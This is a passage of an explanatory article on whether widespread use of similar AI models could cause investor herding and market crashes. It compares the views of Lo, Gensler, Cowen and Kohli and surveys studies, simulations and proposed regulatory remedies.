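The traders in these studies faced different problems. Ross and colleagues gave every trader much the same facts and in effect asked whether an asset was cheap. Hansen and Lee gave traders different hints, so their trades differed even when their reasoning was identical. In the middle range of the fund problem, either staying or withdrawing can be right, depending on what everyone else does, and the prompt gives traders no reason to expect the others to do one rather than the other.

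Similarity also depends on what the models are trying to achieve. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 LLMs and a group of people tasks such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. When the aim was to match another player, two copies of the same LLM gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When the aim was to differ, the copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people, even though the LLMs could often explain that they needed an obscure answer. Pairs of different LLMs showed the same pattern more weakly. This difficulty in choosing differently matters for a crowded trade, where investors would do better to spread out.

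The choice of model can matter as much as the task. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) used 14 LLMs in simulated markets for an asset with a constant value of 14. They measured mispricing as the average squared gap between price and value. It was 0.001 when all the traders used DeepSeek V3 and 113.8 when they all used Llama 3.1 70B, equivalent to a price error of more than 10. The newer Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.05, so a later model is not always riskier. Mixing two models reduced mispricing in some markets but not in others.

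Ouyang and Sui's traders also expected recent price rises to continue, whereas most of Hansen and Lee's ignored the trading history. This is probably because Hansen and Lee gave their traders a private hint with exact odds, which encouraged them to rely on a simple calculation. Ouyang and Sui's traders had no such hint and had to forecast prices from the market's past.

Even the wording of the news can change the result. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, built markets with five traders from each of three small models: Llama, Qwen and Mistral. When they added explanation to a plain announcement of layoffs, Mistral's share of the orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, and the group went from 54 net sell orders to 55 net buy orders. In a follow-up with six other events, they kept the facts the same and added one favourable and one unfavourable comment.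 This shifted an average of 21% of trading decisions from one model to another, and 14% when they repeated the test with different wording.

Their results suggest that LLMs do not all act alike. After one announcement about a share issue, traders in all-Mistral markets placed only buy orders, while those in all-Qwen markets placed only sell orders. But mixing models does not guarantee both buy and sell orders, because some models may place no orders just when opposing trades would help.

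## How does Lo's warning compare with those of Gensler and other regulators?

Gary Gensler began writing about AI and herding at MIT in 2020, six years before Lo's study appeared. He continued as chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and now teaches at MIT again. Both men fear that AI could make many investors act alike, but they give different causes, and the cause affects whether a wider choice of AI suppliers would help.

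### Gensler's argument

Gensler and Bailey (2020), in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*, expected that if most of finance adopted deep learning, the pattern-finding technique behind LLMs, firms would become more uniform and more dependent on one another, while regulation fell behind. Vereckey explains in *This 2020 paper details SEC chair’s concerns about AI and finance* that their precedent was the 2008 crisis, before which the industry had relied too heavily on three credit-rating agencies to assess complicated bundles of debt. They also warned that if many firms' advice chatbots ran on standard software, clients might herd into or out of a whole class of assets.

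In *Isaac Newton to AI*, Gensler (2023), then SEC chair, explained why very few companies might supply AI models. The models need enormous amounts of data and computing power, which favours large companies. Other businesses build products on those companies' models, and people who use the products generate data that can improve the models. Banks and funds may then all receive "the same signal from a base model or data aggregator" (a company that collects data and supplies it to many others), and if that signal is wrong, they all make the same mistake.

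Gensler's best-known remark, as reported in The Hill's *AI-caused financial crisis ‘nearly unavoidable’ without regulation* (2023), is that an AI-caused financial crisis is "nearly unavoidable" within a decade without further regulation. He suggested it would come in the late 2020s or early 2030s. He sounded less certain in May 2026, when he said in EconoFact's *On AI in Finance* (2026) that a crisis might come "maybe in the 2030s". He also predicted that the United States and China would each have one or two dominant LLMs.

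In that interview, Gensler used the film *Her* as an illustration. In it, a man falls in love with an AI assistant and learns, after it goes offline, that it has thousands of other users. Gensler imagined 8,316 banks and insurers losing their model at the same moment. That would be an outage rather than herding, and a firm could protect itself by keeping a second supplier. He added that herding could also happen if everyone followed one company's model. A second supplier helps with that only if its model gives different answers.

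### Where Lo differs

Lo and his co-authors found that more capable models behaved more alike, whichever company made them. Ross and colleagues write that using models from more providers "does not address the dominant driver" of correlated failures. Gensler attributes the similarity to many firms depending on a few suppliers, while Ross and colleagues suggest it may come from good models converging on the same way of interpreting the world.

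The two accounts also have different triggers. Gensler worries about a flaw in a model or data source that much of the industry uses. In the 2026 study, every model could be working as its maker intended and still go wrong because all of them had processed the same misleading material. Frazier describes a case from 2024, when a typing error in an earnings report from the ride-hailing company Lyft forecast that a measure of profitability would rise by 500 basis points (five percentage points) instead of 50. Trading algorithms quickly bought the shares, which rose 60% in after-hours trading before people noticed the mistake. The shared document was enough to cause this, whether or not the algorithms had anything else in common.

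Lo's study is also more cautious than Gensler's public statements. It gives no date or probability for a crisis, and it found that AI traders improved prices when their shared information was accurate.

The two are closer on remedies. Gensler says that most financial regulation deals with individual institutions, and that a risk they all share needs policy for the whole system. Ross and colleagues likewise want someone to test how models behave as a group. Neither has a complete answer. Gensler and Bailey listed several policy tools, but Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023) quotes them as calling these "insufficient to the task".

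The disagreement about causes is also only partial. Axios also quotes Gensler and Bailey's observation that few people know how to build these models and that they tend to have similar backgrounds. Gensler and Bailey also warned that models built on the same data would make highly correlated predictions. Having more suppliers would not solve either problem if they hired from the same universities and trained on the same text. Gensler agreed when EconoFact's interviewer suggested that several models using the same data might reach similar results.

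Ross and colleagues allow that the number of suppliers may matter. An appendix to their study divides the non-corrective part of a model's trades into a component shared with models of the same family, one shared by all the models, and one specific to the individual trader. Mixing families reduces the effect of the first component but not the second, so how much extra suppliers would help depends on how much all models have in common.

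### Would more suppliers help?

In *Stop Worrying That AI Will Cause a Market Crash* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen replied to Gensler that AI probably makes a crash less likely. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI cause a market crash* (2023) excerpts his two main reasons. He expected the number of base models to grow because so many companies were experimenting with AI. He also thought trading firms had good reason to avoid their competitors' models, because a firm that spots rivals using a common model predictably can find the model's weaknesses and trade against them.

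Companies have released many more models, as Cowen predicted, but users have not spread out evenly among them. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, by the independent researcher Saurabh Kohli, cites figures showing that one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. Business spending was less concentrated, with three providers taking 88%. Cowen's point about incentives is also stronger for trading firms than for households, which want sound advice and are not looking for weaknesses in their neighbours' models. Even quantitative funds, which had an incentive to be different, held similar positions in August 2007.

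A formula in Kohli's paper shows how much turns on the similarity of rival models. It estimates how many independent investors a very large group of AI-advised clients is equivalent to:

1 / [(1 − *h*) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)*H*)]

Here *h* is the share of the variation in the AI's views that comes from clients' personal circumstances, which Kohli sets at 0.4. ρ is again a correlation, this time between the views of models from different suppliers. *H* is a standard measure of concentration, the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares. It is 1 for a monopoly and 0.1 for ten equal suppliers.

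| | Consumer market in September 2026 (*H* = 0.66) | Ten equal suppliers (*H* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Rival models have nothing in common (ρ = 0) | 2.5 investors | 16.7 investors |
| Rival models agree as Ross and colleagues estimate (ρ = 0.48) | 2.0 investors | 3.1 investors |

Breaking up the market would make investors' views far more varied if rival models were unrelated, but with the 2026 study's estimate, it would add the equivalent of about one more investor. Kohli took the 0.48 directly from Ross and colleagues, so the second row doesn't confirm that estimate.

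### A test with simulated wealth managers

Kohli also simulated AI agents managing portfolios of 20 large US shares, using real returns from 1990 to 2022. Each agent formed a view, chose investments, checked the client's risk and traded. The agents followed fixed rules and were not LLMs.

Supplier concentration mattered when only one supplier failed. Kohli gave agents a falsely pessimistic view for five days. Prices fell by as much as 1.05% when the view reached only the agents of a dominant supplier with 80% of clients, and by 0.19% when the affected supplier was one of ten equal ones. When agents from every supplier received the false view, prices fell by about 1.2% to 1.3% in both the concentrated market and the evenly divided one. These results support Gensler on the failure of a single supplier and Ross and colleagues on misinformation that reaches everyone.

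Ordinary market-wide selling came mainly from automatic rules meant to protect clients, and concentration did not make it worse. Some agents sold shares whenever prices became more volatile, and others halved a client's exposure after a loss of more than 15%. A fall could therefore set off a selling spiral like that of 2007, but without a lender forcing anyone to sell.

Kohli measured the damage as the AI-driven fall exceeded in only 1% of five-day periods, then tried several ways to reduce it.

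| Measure | Change in severe AI-driven falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal suppliers | No measurable change |
| Much more personalised views | +6% |
| Heavy random variation added to each agent's views | +12% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Capping AI trading on days when it is unusually heavy | −35% |
| Varying the risk rules from client to client | −52% |
| Slower trades, capped trading and varied rules together | −63% |

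The combined measures had no measurable cost to clients. Kohli also replayed past crises with AI agents managing 10% of the market. The agents made the 2020 market fall about 8.6 percentage points deeper, or 2.5 points deeper with the combined measures in place. They did not deepen the 2008 low, because they sold early and began buying back before prices reached the bottom.

The result for ten suppliers partly reflects how Kohli built the simulation. Each client had a target proportion of wealth to keep in equities, so an agent's opinions mostly moved money from one stock to another. An LLM that told clients to leave the stock market altogether could do more harm, and the number of people using it might then matter more. The simulation also left out the rival traders who Cowen expects will try to profit from AI agents' mistakes. Even so, it shows that models with different opinions can still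 sell together if they are attached to the same safety rules, a danger that neither Gensler nor Ross and colleagues put at the centre of their argument.

### What regulators have done

The SEC's one major AI proposal under Gensler addressed conflicts of interest, not herding. In July 2023 the agency proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to check whether the technology they used with investors put the firm's interests ahead of the client's, and to eliminate any such conflict or neutralise its effect. The proposal covered "predictive data analytics", a term that more than a dozen members of Congress considered vague enough to include spreadsheets. Gensler said the rule would not solve the "horizontal" problem of many institutions relying on the same model.

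The SEC withdrew the proposed rule in June 2025, one of 14 proposals dropped together, according to the law firm Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025). The SEC's notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), says the agency will not issue a final version and would need a new proposal to pursue such a rule. The withdrawal matters more for Lo's concern about disloyal advice than for his study of correlated trading, because the rule was meant to catch problems such as a chatbot favouring products with high commissions. It would not have stopped a loyal chatbot from telling a million clients to sell.

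Federal Reserve officials have since treated AI's effect on stability as an open question. Governor Lisa Cook said in a speech (Federal Reserve, 2025) that generative AI in trading could both increase and decrease financial stability. A conference panel in May 2026, recorded in the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), asked whether common AI models could create new forms of herding.

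The scientific advisory committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, went further in a report on AI published in December 2025. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026) summarize the report in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*. They list supplier concentration and model uniformity as separate dangers, but trace much of the uniformity to a small number of base models, an explanation closer to Gensler's than to Lo's.

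They consider it most urgent to revise how much capital (a cushion against losses) and liquidity (ready cash) financial institutions must hold. They also suggest wider use of trading halts, labels on investment funds whose strategies AI determines, and rules that would make AI suppliers bear some of the losses when things go wrong. These are their recommendations, not EU rules. Kohli counts the Bank of England's April 2025 report on AI among several official warnings about herding and concentration, along with reports from the International Monetary Fund and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators.

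### Measuring and reducing similarity between models

Ross and colleagues want audits that measure correlation across many models, because testing one model cannot reveal it. Models that agree may all be right, so an audit would need to do more than count matching answers. It would reveal more by testing whether the models also make the same mistake when given the same bad information.

Their other ideas are questions for further research. Developers might train models to behave differently from one another, or vary the information that each model receives. Kohli's results are discouraging for a crude version of the second idea. Adding random variation to agents' views made them trade far more, and the highest level of variation cost clients the equivalent of 2.26% a year. Useful variety would have to come from different but reasonable ways of analysing an investment.

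Ross and colleagues also suggest requiring firms to disclose which models they use. Regulators could then see which firms an outage or a compromised supplier would affect. But they would learn little about herding from a list of suppliers if rival companies' models behave alike.

Firms have little reason to fix this themselves. Suppose a fund could switch to a less common model that would reduce its profits by $1 million a year. The switch would also reduce expected crash losses by $5 million a year, spread equally over 100 funds. The fund would lose $1 million and gain only $50,000, so it would keep the popular model. If all 100 switched, each would lose $1 million and gain $5 million. Advisers would also find it hard to tell a client that they had chosen a weaker model for the good of the market.

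Regulation could also make models more alike. Axios notes that strict rules might push firms towards the same few respected suppliers, or make different models respond in the same way. Lo's proposal that AI advisers take certification exams could have this effect if developers all trained their models to give the same approved answers.

### Reporting positions without revealing them

Long before he studied LLMs, Lo helped design a way to detect crowded investments. Hedge funds and banks don't want competitors to know what they own, but regulators need to know when too many of them own the same thing. In *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (2011), Abbe, Khandani and Lo showed how firms could add up their exposures without disclosing their individual figures to anyone, including the regulator.

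Suppose three banks hold $0.1 billion, $0.2 billion and $0.3 billion of a risky asset. Each bank privately sends a different random number to each of the others. It then adds the numbers it received to its own holding, subtracts the numbers it sent, and publishes the result. The arithmetic wraps around at 3, as a clock does at 12, so a bank that gets −2 adds 3 and publishes 1.

| | Secret holding | Numbers received | Numbers sent | Published result |
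|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 0.1 | 1.1 and 0.3 | 1.4 and 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Bank B | 0.2 | 1.4 and 2.9 | 1.1 and 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Bank C | 0.3 | 2.1 and 2.3 | 0.3 and 2.9 | 1.5 |

The published results add up to 3.6, which wraps around to 0.6, the correct total in billions. Each random number has been added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. Someone who sees only the published figures can learn the total but nothing else about the banks' holdings. With further steps, firms can use the same approach to calculate how concentrated a market is or how closely their portfolios move together.

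Frazier compares the scheme to a national weather service, which collects readings from many places to warn of storms. Lo was still promoting the scheme in 2018, when he presented it in slides as a possible compromise between privacy and transparency (Lo 2018).

The mathematics cannot stop a bank from reporting a false holding, so Abbe and colleagues would still rely on inspections and penalties. They also assume that the banks don't collude. In the three-bank example, any two could pool their figures and subtract them from the total to work out the third bank's figure.

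This scheme is useful for AI because it would detect a crowded position without anyone having to know whether the cause was a dominant supplier, similar models or ordinary imitation. But it would miss investors who hold different portfolios and are about to receive the same advice to sell. Kohli therefore suggests using encrypted totals to track what AI agents are buying and selling each day. In his simulated economies, an index based on those trades explained 56% of the variation in later severe falls, while supplier concentration explained none of it. The system would also have to include households' accounts, through their brokers, because covering only banks and hedge funds would miss much of the AI advice Lo worries about.

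### Slowing the sales

Trading halts have a similar advantage, because they work without anyone identifying the cause of a fall. US exchanges already stop trading across the market when share prices drop 7% in a day. The pause gives people time to notice a false report or find cash to buy with. It helps less if the models still recommend selling when trading resumes, and by then much of the damage may already be done.

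Measures that slow sales earlier did well in Kohli's simulation. Frazier describes a more thorough version proposed by Albert Kyle, an economist who worked on the official inquiry into the 1987 crash. Traders would state how many shares they wanted to trade and the fastest rate they would accept, and the exchange would fill the order gradually. A million clients could still receive the same advice on the same morning, but their orders would reach the market over hours, giving buyers with a different opinion more time to respond.

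Higher capital requirements would help institutions survive whatever selling remained. Cowen prefers them to rules written specifically for AI, because regulators cannot predict how the technology will develop. He and the European committee largely agree on this, despite their different views of the danger. But capital requirements protect banks and brokers, and would not help a household that sold its shares at the bottom on a chatbot's advice.
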